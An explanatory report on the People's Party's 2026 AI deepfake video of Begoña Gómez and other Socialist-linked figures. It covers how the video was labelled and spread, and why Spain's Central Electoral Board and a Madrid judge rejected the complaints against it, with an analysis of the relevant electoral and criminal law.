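# The Spanish legal and electoral response to the People's Party deepfake of Begoña Gómez

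## What did the video show, and how did the parties react?

In October 2026, five weeks before a general election, Spain's main conservative party, the People's Party (Partido Popular, PP), posted a video on its official social media accounts in which six people linked to the governing Socialists appear to admit to misconduct. The PP, then in opposition, had used artificial intelligence to imitate their faces and voices, and none of them had said the words. The best known of the six is Begoña Gómez, the wife of Pedro Sánchez, who led both the government and the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE).

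Such a video is usually called a deepfake. The European Union's AI Act, the main EU law on artificial intelligence, defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles a real person and would falsely appear authentic. The last condition matters here because the PP's main defence was that nobody could mistake its video for the real thing.

The PSOE and two of the people imitated in the video filed complaints with the electoral authorities and the courts. By 3 December, the election was over, and the highest electoral board and two criminal judges had rejected their complaints.

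### The calendar

Sánchez had brought the election forward to Sunday 29 November 2026. The official campaign began on Friday 13 November, according to Qué!'s *Deepfakes en la campaña electoral del 29-N* (2026). The PP posted its video 23 days earlier, during what Spaniards call the pre-campaign. In this period, between the calling of an election and the official start of the campaign, parties may not yet ask for votes.

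Most polls at the time showed the PP winning but needing the far-right party Vox to govern. The right did win, as *Video sætter nettet i brand efter Spaniens valg* (Erfurth, 2026) reported from Denmark in an article about a different AI video that was fooling thousands of people after the vote. Sánchez was only acting prime minister by the time the last ruling came on 3 December.

### The video and the people in it

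The PP posted the video on X at 22:18 on Wednesday 21 October, according to Token Runner's *The Small Print* (2026), an article and short film from a small site about AI. Many accounts date the video to 22 October, the day newspapers reported on it. The PP also posted it on Instagram and TikTok. The video is vertical and lasts a little over 45 seconds, with the closing card appearing at 46.5 seconds.

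The video spread quickly. On 22 October, the news agency Europa Press reported more than 500,000 views on Instagram and more than 200,000 on TikTok. Token Runner recorded 1,383,910 views on the X post on 28 October. The total of about two million is only a rough measure of reach, because one person can view a video more than once and the platforms count views differently.

The six people are Gómez; José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, a former Socialist prime minister; José Luis Ábalos, a former transport minister; Santos Cerdán, a former senior PSOE official; Montse Mínguez, a former party spokeswoman; and Leire Díez, a former party member. The list comes from *Begoña Gómez lleva a tribunales el vídeo que el PP hizo* (2026), by the Basque public broadcaster EITB.

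The script repeats a pun on *zurdo*, which means left-handed and, colloquially, left-wing. Each confession takes the form "if doing this is *zurdo*, then I'm *zurdo*". The imitation of Gómez says that if "having a chair because my husband is the prime minister" is a lefty thing, then she is a lefty. A similar line about taking kickbacks supplied the headline of El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026). The PP seems to have borrowed the word from its opponents. Crónica Central's *El PSOE anuncia posibles acciones legales contra el PP por un vídeo* (2026), a digest of coverage by five news outlets, describes the video as a reply to an earlier PSOE campaign. One of the reports it lists, from La Vanguardia, connects that campaign with the word *zurdos*.

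Other lines concern paying for sex and, in Zapatero's case, hiding jewellery in a safe. In perhaps the gravest line, Díez's double admits to having "hired thugs" to get the judge Beatriz Biedma out of the way, according to El Español's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo con IA* (2026). Biedma investigated Sánchez's brother.

Gómez's line also alludes to a real case. In April 2024, a Madrid judge opened a criminal investigation of her over suspected influence peddling and corruption in business, which came to include her chair at the Complutense University of Madrid. She is suspected, roughly, of using her position as the prime minister's wife to advance her career. She denies any wrongdoing. The Guardian still described the investigation as ongoing on 23 October 2026, so the video had her confess to something no court had found. In her favour, EITB had reported in May that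 the UCO, the central investigative unit of the Civil Guard, concluded that the creation of the chair followed the rules. That police finding does not settle whether Gómez would have got the chair had she been married to someone else.

The PP probably released only one video, although some reports mention several. Sky TG24's *Deep fake in campagna elettorale, la mossa inedita dei popolari* (2026) describes a whole series, and Público's *Una jueza rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez al PP* (2026) uses the plural in summarising the judge's decision but the singular in its headline. The plural is most likely loose wording, since one video contains six separate confessions and the PP posted it on at least three platforms. EITB, El Español and Token Runner all describe a single video, and the legal actions by Díez and Gómez both concern lines spoken in it.

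### The AI notice

The PP labelled the video with the words *Contenido generado con IA* ("content generated with AI") along the bottom of the picture, though they may have been hard to read.

Token Runner measured the notice on frames of the PP's own file, 768 pixels wide and 1,344 high. The full line of text took up about 1.6% of the frame's height and the capital letters about 1.1%, or some 15 pixels. If the video fills a phone screen 15 centimetres tall, the capitals are less than two millimetres high. The lettering was also semi-transparent. The notice was missing from the closing card, which implies that it stayed on screen until then. Its absence there probably matters less than its size and faintness, because an end card usually carries a logo or a slogan and no faces.

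Token Runner is a minor outlet, so a second set of measurements would be useful, but its description agrees with The Guardian's of 23 October. The Guardian described the words at the bottom as tiny and nearly transparent, according to a summary in *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), published by the AI incident site Bot Mutiny.

The Guardian described the video less than two days after the PP posted it, and Token Runner described it a week after. Neither mentions any change to the video, such as a notice added after the criticism began, but neither says it compared the file with an earlier copy. They also don't mention a disclosure in the text of the post or a label applied by X, Instagram or TikTok. This report therefore assumes that the only disclosure was a small, faint notice inside the picture, present for as long as the imitated people were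 speaking. Unlike a line in the post, a notice inside the picture has the advantage of staying with the video when somebody downloads it and sends it on.

El País asked a group of lawyers about the video, and accounts of their answers differ. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Guardian, most of nine experts thought the video was not illegal because it carried an AI label and had the tone of political satire. Token Runner's weaker account, based on a syndicated copy of the El País article, is safer to rely on. In that account, more than half a dozen lawyers agreed that the law leaves wide room for satire, and the newspaper did not write that the video was "not illegal".

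### The argument between the parties

The PP defended the video from the first day and did not apologise for using a deepfake. Borja Sémper, its national spokesman, praised the "originality" of the idea, and Ester Muñoz, its spokeswoman in Congress, also defended the video, according to Barrionuevo (2026), in *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE*. The party invoked a right to satire and said its target was hypocrisy. El Plural's *El PP traspasa todos los límites al suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026), a hostile account from a left-leaning site, reports that the party accused Sánchez personally of hypocrisy.

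Sémper gave the fullest version of the defence. He told reporters that if the PP had maliciously tried to make people believe that the characters were real, "then we'd have a problem", but everyone could see that the party was using digital tools to expose how the Socialists operate. In the remarks that The Guardian and elDiario.es reported, he did not rely on the notice, which was probably wise given how small it was. The script does support his claim that viewers could tell the scenes were not real, because politicians do not take turns confessing in matching punchlines.

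The PSOE called the video "lamentable" on 22 October and said it was considering a lawsuit. The next day, Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, called it "a colossal lie" on the public broadcaster TVE and said it was intolerable for a party to tell it on its official accounts. He said anyone not used to AI could very easily confuse the video with reality.

López and Sémper disagree about whether ordinary viewers were fooled, and neither offered any evidence. A survey of people who had seen the video on a phone would have been more informative than both statements. But even a viewer who knows the speaker is a fake still receives the message that the real Díez sent thugs after a judge. That accusation is what injures her, and the PP's reply that everybody recognised the imitation does not address it.

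Sánchez spoke about the video in an interview for the podcast *Keep it cutre*, published on 28 October. He said the PP was using AI in a "brazen and irresponsible" way and disclosed that Gómez, his wife, had filed a complaint over the imitation of her image. He also accused the PP of "techniques of harassers" and criticised its leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, for "validating" the video, as reported in El Español's *Begoña Gómez denuncia al PP por suplantar su imagen en el vídeo* (2026). After Sánchez, himself a candidate, announced the complaint in this pre-campaign interview, it was hard to separate the complaint from the election.

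The PP responded sarcastically by asking the PSOE whether it had also taken action against Leire Díez (Cruz Martín, 2026, *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo*). The question was a jab because Díez was an embarrassment to the Socialists. The press calls her the party's *fontanera* (plumber, or fixer), and she was a suspect in a criminal investigation.

Academics were less divided than the parties. The views of these three were compatible, partly because they were answering different questions. Íñigo Navarro, a former dean of law at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, thought that in context everyone knew the six had not said those things. Juan Antonio Lascuraín, professor of criminal law at the Autonomous University of Madrid, distinguished the video's legality from whether it was appropriate or ethical. José Javier Olivas, who researches populism and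 conspiracy theories at Spain's distance-learning university, called the video a "red line" in campaigning and thought that putting words in other people's mouths was disinformation.

### The PP's AI videos of 2025

The PP had posted a similar video on 26 February 2025. "The Island of Corruption", an AI-generated parody of the reality show "The Island of Temptations", showed a shirtless Sánchez on a beach. Gómez also appeared, in swimwear, along with Ábalos and others whom the PP associated with corruption, as described in *Opposition party's 'Corruption Island' video angers Dominican Republic* (2025).

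The television show is filmed in the Dominican Republic, and the PP's video included the country's flag and a map. The Dominican foreign ministry protested the next day, and Sánchez apologised, Reuters reported. After this protest, the PP took the video down. Party sources told the Catalan newspaper Ara, in *Sánchez in a swimsuit or Errejón on 8-M*, that the dispute had only spread the video further and that they would not give up "any tool to fight the government".

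A second AI video followed less than two weeks later, for International Women's Day on 8 March. Xavier Tomàs, a political communication consultant, told Ara that it was meant to demotivate women who usually vote for the left. Ara also reported that the PP had set up a team at its headquarters to work exclusively with AI. The PP did so partly to reach young voters, among whom Vox, its rival on the right, was well ahead.

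The PP already had an established practice of making such videos, and staff for it, when it released the 2026 video. Nobody could mistake the earlier scene of politicians in swimwear on a beach for news footage. But in 2026 the party used the likenesses and cloned voices of similar figures to deliver first-person admissions on subjects that judges were investigating.

### The legal steps, 22 October to 3 December

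Díez acted first, bringing a *querella*, or private prosecution, a formal criminal accusation that makes the accuser a party to the case. She alleged calumny (falsely accusing someone of a crime), an attack on her moral integrity, and digital identity theft, according to the journalist Alexis Sánchez in *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo manipulado* (2026). She also wanted the post removed, according to The Objective's *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo con IA* (2026). Token Runner was reading view counts off the post five days later, so it was still up then.

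Leire Díez had taken her case to the Audiencia Nacional, a central court in Madrid for certain serious crimes, which refused it within four days. Token Runner notes that the court refused on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on the merits of her accusation. Lillo (2026), in *La Audiencia Nacional rechaza la querella de Leire Díez contra el PP*, reports that the judge also criticized her, saying that the matter was personal and that she may have sued to draw attention away from her own position as a suspect.

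Gómez chose the lighter instrument, a *denuncia* or complaint, which reports alleged facts to the authorities without making the person who files it a party. Separately, at Díez's request, a civil court summoned the PP to a conciliation hearing, where the two sides may settle before any lawsuit. The other steps, in order:

- **22 October:** The PSOE says it is considering suing the PP, in a Europa Press report carried as Público's *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP tras suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026).
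- **23 October:** Díez files her private prosecution against the PP.
- **27 October:** The Audiencia Nacional declines to take it up.
- **28 October:** Sánchez makes Gómez's complaint public.
- **19 November:** The Central Electoral Board, the highest of the boards that supervise Spanish elections, rejects a complaint from the PSOE, ten days before the vote.
- **3 December:** A judge, named as María de Torres by Rodríguez Corchado (2026), in *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez*, refuses to open a case on Gómez's complaint and treats the video as protected political criticism, as Barrionuevo (2026), in *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*, reports.

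## Why did the Central Electoral Board reject the Socialist complaint?

The Central Electoral Board (Junta Electoral Central, JEC) rejected the PSOE's complaint because it found that the video did not breach the principle of transparency that parties must respect. It therefore saw no reason to grant the PSOE's request to send the recording to the public prosecutor, according to Aduriz (2026) in *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Tellado por pedir el voto*.

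The Central Electoral Board rejected the complaint mainly because Spain's electoral law has very few rules on whether campaign material is truthful, and none on whether a party made it with AI. The law's detailed rules cover when parties may campaign, where they may advertise and what governments may do with public money.

### The boards and their powers

Boards consisting mainly of judges supervise Spanish elections under the general electoral law of 1985, known as the LOREG. Zone boards, which cover judicial districts, are at the lowest level. Provincial boards are above them, and the Central Electoral Board (JEC), the only permanent board, is at the top. Regional elections can also have a regional board.

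Local disputes usually start at a lower-level electoral board. On 3 November 2026, the Madrid board sided with the PSOE over promotional gifts that the PP had been handing out in two districts of the capital, and told the PP to stop, according to El Plural's *El PP de Madrid se salta la ley electoral* (2026). The losing side can appeal to a higher board. In 2023, the Balearic board ruled that Francina Armengol, the islands' Socialist president and a candidate for re-election, had broken the law by announcing subsidies for a four-day working week during an official visit. Her government appealed, and the Central Electoral Board (JEC) confirmed the decision, Noudiari reported.

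The JEC's thirteen members are eight Supreme Court judges, chosen by lot, and five professors of law, political science or sociology, whom the parties in Congress are supposed to propose jointly. The lottery makes it hard for a party to pack the board, but members still disagree. In another case in the same campaign, they split seven to five and overrode their own lawyers, who had proposed only a warning, according to Barrionuevo (2026), *La mayoría conservadora de la Junta Electoral Central impuso el expediente sancionador*.

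Under article 19 of Spain's general electoral law (LOREG), the Central Electoral Board (JEC) can issue binding instructions to the lower boards, decide complaints and appeals, and punish breaches of electoral law that are not crimes. It can also order someone to stop doing something and refer suspected crimes to the prosecutor.

The Central Electoral Board (JEC) can impose only small fines. Article 153 sets them at €300 to €3,000 for public authorities and officials and €100 to €1,000 for private individuals, with higher amounts for breaches of the rules on opinion polls. The JEC fined Sánchez €2,200 for electoral remarks at an official press conference in Brussels on 30 June 2023, three weeks before a general election. A fine of that size does not deter a national party, although it does bring embarrassing press coverage.

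An order to stop can have more serious consequences, because ignoring it may be a crime. Quim Torra, then president of Catalonia, lost his office in 2020 after the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for disobeying the Central Electoral Board. He had refused to remove political symbols from public buildings during the 2019 campaign.

Appeals between boards are fast, with 24 hours for the losing side to appeal and five days for the higher board to decide. After the JEC, the only route is the administrative chamber of the Supreme Court, which is slow. Sánchez argued there that his fine restricted his freedom of expression, but the court rejected his appeal, according to The Conservative's *Spain's Supreme Court Upholds Fine against Sánchez for Breaching Electoral Neutrality* (2025). That report appeared in February 2025, nineteen months after the press conference. The PSOE could appeal the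 ruling on the AI video to the same court, normally within two months, but the court could not have ruled before the vote.

### What the electoral law covers

Four parts of the LOREG could conceivably apply to a video that a party posts before the official campaign, but none fits well.

Article 50 is mainly about governments. From the day an election is called, public authorities may not organise or pay for events that advertise their achievements. According to Diario de León's *La Junta Electoral abre un expediente a Sánchez* (2026), the JEC opened a case against Sánchez on 15 October on suspicion that he had used public resources for electioneering in a press conference at the prime minister's official residence after calling the election. The PP was in opposition and posted its video on party accounts, so this rule didn't apply. Article 50 also defines an election campaign as the lawful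 activities by which parties and candidates seek votes.

Article 53 bars parties from advertising during the pre-campaign on posters or commercial hoardings, or through advertisements in the press, on radio or in other digital media, but it protects their ordinary political activity and freedom of expression. A post on a party's own account is hard to describe as an advertisement in digital media, at least if the party doesn't pay to promote it. The confessions in the video attack the Socialists but don't include an appeal to vote for the PP. Paid promotion or a closing appeal for votes would have helped the PSOE's case under this article more than the fake voices did.

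Article 58 bis is the only part of the law that deals directly with digital campaigning. It covers parties' use of personal data, the propaganda they send electronically and the propaganda they pay to place on social networks. The propaganda must be prominently identified as electoral, but a party could comply by writing "electoral propaganda" on a deepfake without mentioning AI.

The remaining provision is article 8, which gives the boards the task of guaranteeing the transparency and objectivity of the electoral process, and equality within it. This wording is broad enough to cover almost anything, including a fabricated confession. But it defines the boards' purpose without specifying what a party may not publish, so it is a weak basis for a punishment.

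Parliament did not write these rules with synthetic media in mind. The LOREG made no reference to new technologies or social networks until 2019, according to *Digitalización, desinformación, noticias falsas y garantías del derecho de participación política* (2025), a set of slides from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university. Article 58 bis, which Parliament passed in December 2018, first applied to the 2019 elections. The JEC had partly filled the gap with a 2007 instruction on electronic propaganda and a 2011 instruction on how to interpret article 53. Both instructions predate convincing voice cloning, and the AI bill that would give the JEC a role in supervising the technology was still only a proposal.

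### What the PSOE asked for

The PSOE was still considering a complaint on 24 October, according to El Plural's *El PP lleva los 'deepfakes' a la campaña y abre una batalla* (2026), so it filed during the 26 days before the ruling. It wanted the JEC to refer the video to the prosecutor. This was an ambitious request because it asked an electoral body to treat a rival party's campaign material as a possible crime.

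Newspapers disagreed about whether the filing was an appeal (*recurso*), which would mean that a lower board had already ruled, or a complaint (*denuncia*). El Plural's *La JEC abre expediente a Tellado, rechaza el recurso del PSOE* (2026) calls it a *recurso* in the headline and a *denuncia* in the line below. Crónica Central's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra un vídeo* (2026) uses both words in the opposite order.

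The Socialist complaint probably went straight to the Central Electoral Board (JEC) rather than reaching it on appeal from a provincial board. The PP's national accounts had published the video to the whole country, so no provincial board was the obvious place to file. The JEC was also handling Vox's complaints against the public broadcaster RTVE directly at the time, and Spanish journalists use *recurso* ("appeal") loosely for any formal challenge. None of this is conclusive, but the text of the ruling would settle the question.

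It is also unclear how the PP answered the complaint. It had publicly defended the video as satire and may have repeated that defence before the JEC. It could also have made the simpler argument that no article of the electoral law prohibited the video.

### The ruling of 19 November

Reports of the outcome also differ. According to El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026), the JEC dismissed the complaint, which implies that it examined the merits. According to El Plural's subheading, the JEC refused to admit the complaint.

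The decision is better described as a dismissal, because the JEC reached a view on whether the video breached the principle of transparency, and it could hardly have done so without considering the substance. El Plural's headline also uses "rejecting" for the PSOE's challenge but "not admitting" for Vox's complaints against RTVE. The subheading seems to have merged the two outcomes to save space.

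The reasoning, as far as it is known, is short:

- The video does not breach the transparency that the law requires of parties.
- There is therefore no ground for sending it to the prosecutor.

El País's headline, as reproduced by Crónica Central, described the video as made with the "novel instrument" of AI. The phrase is in quotation marks, so it is presumably the Board's own.

"Transparency" most likely refers to the source of the message. The PP published the video under its own name on its official accounts, so every viewer could know which party was attacking which. Article 58 bis protects this kind of openness, which an anonymous video circulating on WhatsApp would lack. On this reading, the JEC did not have to decide whether anyone believed that Gómez was really speaking.

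The phrase "novel instrument" could support the rejection in two ways. The JEC may have meant that AI is too new for the electoral law to contain a rule about it, so there was nothing to enforce. In that case, parliament could change the answer in future cases by passing a rule. Or the JEC may have meant that AI is just another tool, like a cartoon or an impersonator, for a familiar kind of political attack and needs no special treatment. A deepfake would then be acceptable whenever a sketch with actors would be.

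It is also unclear whether the JEC gave any weight to the small AI notice in the picture. If it did, the ruling is narrower than it looks, and a party that left out the notice might lose a similar case. It is also not known whether the JEC considered the EU's AI Act, which covers deepfakes but is separate from the electoral law that the JEC applies, or whether any member dissented.

Some coverage overstated the decision. OK Diario, a right-wing news site, reported that the JEC "endorses" the video, in a headline that appears in Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026). The JEC found no breach of electoral law, which leaves open whether the video defamed anyone or misused their image. A civil court had by then summoned the PP to the conciliation hearing with Díez.

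### Tellado and the other cases

On the same day, the JEC opened a sanction case against Miguel Tellado, the PP's secretary general. He had asked for votes in an interview on the public channel TVE before the campaign began, according to Crónica Central's *La Junta Electoral Central abre expediente a Miguel Tellado* (2026). Opening a case is not a finding of guilt, and the maximum fine was €3,000.

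On the same day, the JEC acted against a politician who had asked for votes two or three weeks too early and rejected the complaint about his party's fabricated confessions. These decisions make more sense if electoral law aims to give every party an equal start than if it aims to protect voters from deception. A request for votes is also easy to identify from a recording, without any judgment about truth or satire.

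Even the rule against asking for votes too early produced uneven results. Borja Sémper, the PP spokesman who defended the video, had also broken it, in a radio interview on Onda Cero. The JEC reminded him of the rule but opened no case, according to RTVC's *La Junta Electoral recuerda a Sémper que no se puede pedir* (2026). The reminder became public on 22 October, the day he praised the video's originality. The JEC may have treated Tellado more harshly because his party had already been warned. But on the day it opened the case against him, it cleared Santiago Abascal, the leader of Vox, of the same accusation, so the exact words of each interview probably mattered too.

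The closest comparison with the AI video is a PP complaint about a video of Sánchez out running with Carlos Cuerpo, a member of his government. The JEC dismissed that complaint on 5 November because it found no electoral propaganda, no public resources and no express request for votes, according to The Objective's *La Junta Electoral rechaza la denuncia del PP por el vídeo* (2026). The complaint did not allege that the video was faked, so the decision is no precedent on deepfakes, but it does show which criteria the JEC considers for pre-campaign videos. At least two of them would have favoured the PP's deepfake, since the PP was in opposition and the script contained confessions and no appeal for votes. It is harder to say whether the deepfake was propaganda, because an attack on a rival five weeks before an election is plainly meant to affect votes.

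The JEC was willing to use its stronger powers in another case. In the campaign "Te cedo mi voto" ("I give you my vote"), citizens offered to vote on behalf of immigrants who had no right to vote. After a complaint from Vox, the JEC ordered the campaign to stop as "contrary to the purity of the process", according to El Salto's *La Junta Electoral Central ordena cesar "Te cedo mi voto"* (2026). It also referred the matter to the prosecutor (Díaz-Merry, *Elecciones generales 2026*, 2026), as the PSOE had wanted it to do with the deepfake.

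The JEC probably referred the vote-lending campaign to the prosecutor, but not the deepfake, because the campaign concerned the act of voting, where the LOREG has firm rules, while the PP's video concerned what voters might think of six people. Article 4, for example, requires people to vote in person. Vagueness alone doesn't explain the different outcomes, since "purity of the process" is about as vague as "transparency". The JEC had shelved a case about the same vote-lending campaign in 2021, which shows that it can change its position, and it may do so on deepfakes too.

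The lack of a rule on deepfakes is enough to explain the JEC's decision without assuming a political motive, and there is little evidence that the board was favouring the right. Telecinco's *La Junta Electoral abre expedientes sancionadores a Félix Bolaños, Pablo Bustinduy* (2026) reports that the JEC opened cases on 23 November against two ministers, Félix Bolaños and Pablo Bustinduy, and a television journalist, Silvia Intxaurrondo. The seven-to-five vote that Barrionuevo attributes to a conservative majority was on Intxaurrondo's case, which followed a complaint from Vox. But the JEC also rejected three of Vox's complaints against RTVE, turned down the PP over the running video and acted against the PP's own secretary general.

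### How well the reasoning holds up

The JEC was probably right not to punish the PP. Article 153 of the electoral law allows it to fine breaches of that law's mandatory rules, and it is hard to name one that the PP broke. Article 25 of the Spanish Constitution also forbids punishing people for conduct that was not an offence when they did it. A fine based only on the general duty in article 8 of the electoral law would have been easy to challenge in the Supreme Court.

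Electoral boards also have good reason to avoid ruling on whether campaign claims are true. Campaigns are full of exaggeration and unfair accusations, and complaints would multiply if the JEC began to rule on them. It would have to decide within days, in the middle of a campaign, and its members sometimes split seven to five. The party that lost the ruling would accuse the board of interfering in the election, possibly with good reason.

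The finding on transparency is too narrow to be a satisfactory answer to deepfakes. If the PP had posted a video of a realistic Gómez admitting to corruption, with no pun and no AI notice, voters would know from the account name who had published it, but not that the confession was fake. If identifying the source is enough, the Board would have to accept that video too. If the finding depends on the AI notice or the obvious comedy, other parties need to know that.

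The Board's reason for not referring the case to the prosecutor is also weak. The absence of a transparency breach doesn't show that no crime occurred, because a party can make a false accusation openly. The decision may still be correct, since defamation in Spain normally requires a private prosecution by the injured person. A referral might therefore have had no effect, and the complaint came from the PSOE rather than from any of the six people in the video.

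AI was hardly new to Spanish politics by November 2026. The PP had been posting AI parodies since February 2025. A month before that, the journal *Revista de Derecho Político* had published an article on AI in election campaigns and their democratic effects. *El uso de la inteligencia artificial en las campañas electorales* (Rubio, 2025) lists the reactions of electoral bodies among the first responses to the technology, along with legislation and self-regulation. A serving member of the JEC, Carlos Vidal Prado, spoke at the conference behind the Congreso de los Diputados' *Jornadas conmemorativas 40 aniversario de la Ley Orgánica del Régimen Electoral General*, where another session dealt with digital technology in campaigns. The legal question was still new because parliament had not addressed it.

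The JEC ruled on 19 November, 29 days after the PP posted the video and long after it had received its roughly two million views. By then, nothing the JEC could do would have made much difference to what voters had seen. The PSOE was responsible for part of the delay. A removal order in the first days might have limited the spread, although copies would have survived and the news coverage would have brought more viewers.

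An instruction would be a better tool than a ruling on a single video. The JEC issued one on electronic propaganda in 2007, more than a decade before parliament added anything about digital campaigning to the LOREG. It could not create new offences this way, but it could explain what transparency requires when a party imitates a real person, including how large a notice must be and how long it must stay on screen. It would need to issue the instruction before an election is called, so that no party could complain that the rules had changed halfway through.

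## Why did a judge refuse to open a criminal case on Begoña Gómez's complaint?

Judge María de Torres refused to open a case because she thought the video was not a crime. Público reports that she found no "hounding or humiliation" of Gómez. The judge also regarded the video as political criticism within the limits of free expression, and she noted that Gómez had continued to campaign for the Socialists.

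The judge's conclusion was probably correct. Spain has no specific offence of imitating a person with AI, and the closest offences were written to address stalking, fake profiles and false accusations. Her point about the campaign is harder to defend, because a person can keep appearing in public after being humiliated.

### The complaint

Gómez filed her complaint against the PP between 21 October, when the party posted the video, and 28 October, when Sánchez disclosed the complaint. The exact day and the court are unclear. She most likely filed it with an ordinary investigating court in Madrid, since the PP has its headquarters there and the Audiencia Nacional would presumably have turned her away as it did Díez.

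The offence she alleged is also uncertain. EITB and El Español say the complaint was for impersonating her image (*suplantación de imagen*), while the headline of *Pedro Sánchez anuncia una denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP* (Zahinos González, 2026) refers to impersonating her identity. Neither phrase is the name of a crime in Spain's Criminal Code.

Article 172 ter of the Code deals with stalking, and its fifth paragraph punishes anyone who uses a person's image without consent to place adverts or open fake profiles, and so causes "harassment, hounding or humiliation". Judge De Torres ruled out all three in nearly the same words, so Gómez probably relied on this article, perhaps alongside other offences.

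The form of Gómez's filing supports the same conclusion. A stalking case can start with a simple complaint from the victim, but a defamation case needs a private prosecution, with a lawyer and a prior attempt at conciliation. The only exception is for insults to public officials about their work, and Gómez holds no office. Her complaint got a judge to look at the video quickly and cheaply, but it left defamation out of the case.

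She may also have wanted the video taken down. Since 2022, judges investigating online crimes have been able to order the provisional removal of illegal content as one of their first steps. It is not known whether Gómez asked for such an order, but a judge who saw no crime would have had no basis for granting one.

Naming the PP as the culprit created a smaller difficulty. Under Spanish law, organisations can be criminally liable only for offences the Code expressly specifies. These have included degrading treatment since 2022, but not stalking or defamation. A case over either would have required identifying the people who wrote the script, cloned the voices and approved the post. That is ordinary investigative work, and the PP never denied making the video, so this difficulty alone would have been a poor reason to refuse the complaint.

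### Why imitating someone with AI is not a crime in itself

The Criminal Code defines offences by what a person does to somebody else, such as deceiving them for money, threatening them or destroying their reputation, and the tool used rarely matters. If someone imitates a voice with AI to commit fraud, for example, the Code punishes the fraud rather than the imitation. Article 4 also forbids judges to apply a criminal law to cases that it does not expressly cover, so de Torres could not extend an existing offence to the deepfake by analogy.

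A government bill supports this reading. On 7 July 2026, the prime minister's office presented a bill to update the protection of honour, privacy and image for social networks and artificial intelligence (La Moncloa, 2026). The bill concerns protection under civil law, through lawsuits between private parties.

An earlier government bill, from March 2025, proposed a criminal offence. The bill was mainly about protecting minors online, but its new article 173 bis would also cover adults. The article would impose one to two years in prison on anyone who, without permission and in order to harm a person's moral integrity, spreads a realistic AI imitation of them in a sexual or gravely degrading situation. Even this article would have fit the PP's video poorly, because a pun about a university chair is not sexual and is hardly gravely degrading.

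A complaint about a political deepfake therefore has to use an older offence and satisfy every element of it. These are the main candidates:

| Offence | Elements | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking (article 172 ter, paragraph 1) | Insistent and repeated conduct of a kind listed in the article, without legitimate authority, that alters the normal course of the victim's daily life | Three months to two years in prison, or a fine |
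| Misuse of an image (article 172 ter, paragraph 5) | Use of a person's image without consent for adverts or fake profiles, causing harassment, hounding or humiliation | Three months to one year in prison, or a fine |
| Degrading treatment (article 173) | Treatment that degrades a person and seriously damages their moral integrity | Six months to two years in prison |
| Usurping civil status (article 401) | Taking over another person's legal identity | Six months to three years in prison |
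| Calumny (articles 205 to 207) | Accusing someone of a crime, knowing that the accusation is false or with reckless disregard for the truth | If made publicly, six months to two years in prison, or a fine |
| Insult (articles 208 to 210) | A serious attack on someone's dignity or reputation; a factual claim counts only if it is knowingly false or reckless | A fine |

### How well the offences fit the video

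The video clearly does not amount to stalking in the ordinary sense. Article 172 ter lists following or watching someone, trying to contact them, misusing their personal data to order goods or services, and attacking their freedom or property. A public video does none of these things to Gómez. The conduct must also be insistent and repeated, and this was a single video. Even counting the party's "Island of Corruption" parody of February 2025, which also showed her, two videos in twenty months do not meet that requirement.

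The paragraph on misuse of an image fits much more closely. It does not mention repetition or a change in the victim's daily life. The typical case would be a man putting a former partner's photograph on a dating site so that strangers harass her. A seminar text from the Universitat de València, where the criminal lawyer Paz Lloria García works on digital violence, describes the wider problem as the use of digital means to subject and control women. The PP had a different aim, to beat Gómez's husband in an election, but the paragraph doesn't require any particular motive.

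It is debatable whether the PP's conduct fits the wording of the offence. The party did not open a fake profile, because it posted the video under its own name. The video might count as an advert (*anuncio*), since it promoted a party's cause to the public. A prosecutor would also have to argue that a synthetic likeness is "the image of a person". That seems reasonable when everyone recognises the person, but a defence lawyer would answer that criminal laws must be read strictly. Even if Gómez won both arguments, she would still have to show harassment, hounding or humiliation, and de Torres rejected her complaint on that point.

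Degrading treatment under Article 173 requires more serious harm. The article is meant for conduct that treats a person as worthless, such as prolonged bullying or forcing someone to do something humiliating in front of others. The imitation of Gómez says one sentence about her chair. She had good reason to resent it, but the accusation had already been in the news for more than two years.

Usurping civil status is probably the worst fit of all the offences, though it sounds like the obvious one for an identity complaint. Spanish courts understand it as assuming another person's identity with some permanence to exercise their rights, for example by living as that person and claiming an inheritance. The PP did not sign, claim or obtain anything as Begoña Gómez.

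Gómez would have struggled to prove calumny even if she had brought a private prosecution. Calumny requires an accusation of a specific crime, and getting a university chair because of one's husband is favouritism, which may or may not be criminal. A judge applied this requirement in August 2026, when he shelved a calumny case that the former politician Íñigo Errejón had brought against the actress Elisa Mouliáa. According to Crónica Central's *El juez archiva la querella de Íñigo Errejón contra Elisa Mouliáa* (2026), the judge found that her statements did not attribute criminal conduct to him.

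Gómez could fairly reply that viewers knew a judge was investigating her for influence peddling, so they would take the line as an admission of that crime. She would then have to show that the PP knew the accusation was false or didn't care whether it was true. The Civil Guard's finding that the creation of the chair followed the rules would help her, but the PP would point to the open investigation. Díez has a much stronger claim to have been accused of a crime, because hiring thugs to get rid of a judge is plainly criminal.

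Insult does not require an accusation of crime, but it has to be serious, and the penalty is only a fine. Article 148 of the electoral law (LOREG) raises prison sentences to the top of their range when someone commits calumny or insult during an election campaign and in connection with it. It would have added little here, because the PP posted the video before the official campaign began and insult carries no prison sentence to raise. A prosecutor might argue that leaving the post online into the campaign was enough for the article to apply, but courts normally treat a publication offence as complete on the day of publication.

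### What the judge decided

De Torres refused to take up the complaint at the outset, a decision known as an inadmission. Under article 269 of the Criminal Procedure Act, a judge must look into reported facts unless they do not amount to a crime or the complaint is manifestly false. The facts were not really in dispute, since the PP had published the video and defended it, so she could answer the legal question without an investigation. Even so, news of the decision came at least 36 days after the filing and four days after the election.

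She gave at least four reasons, each of which bears on a different part of the offences.

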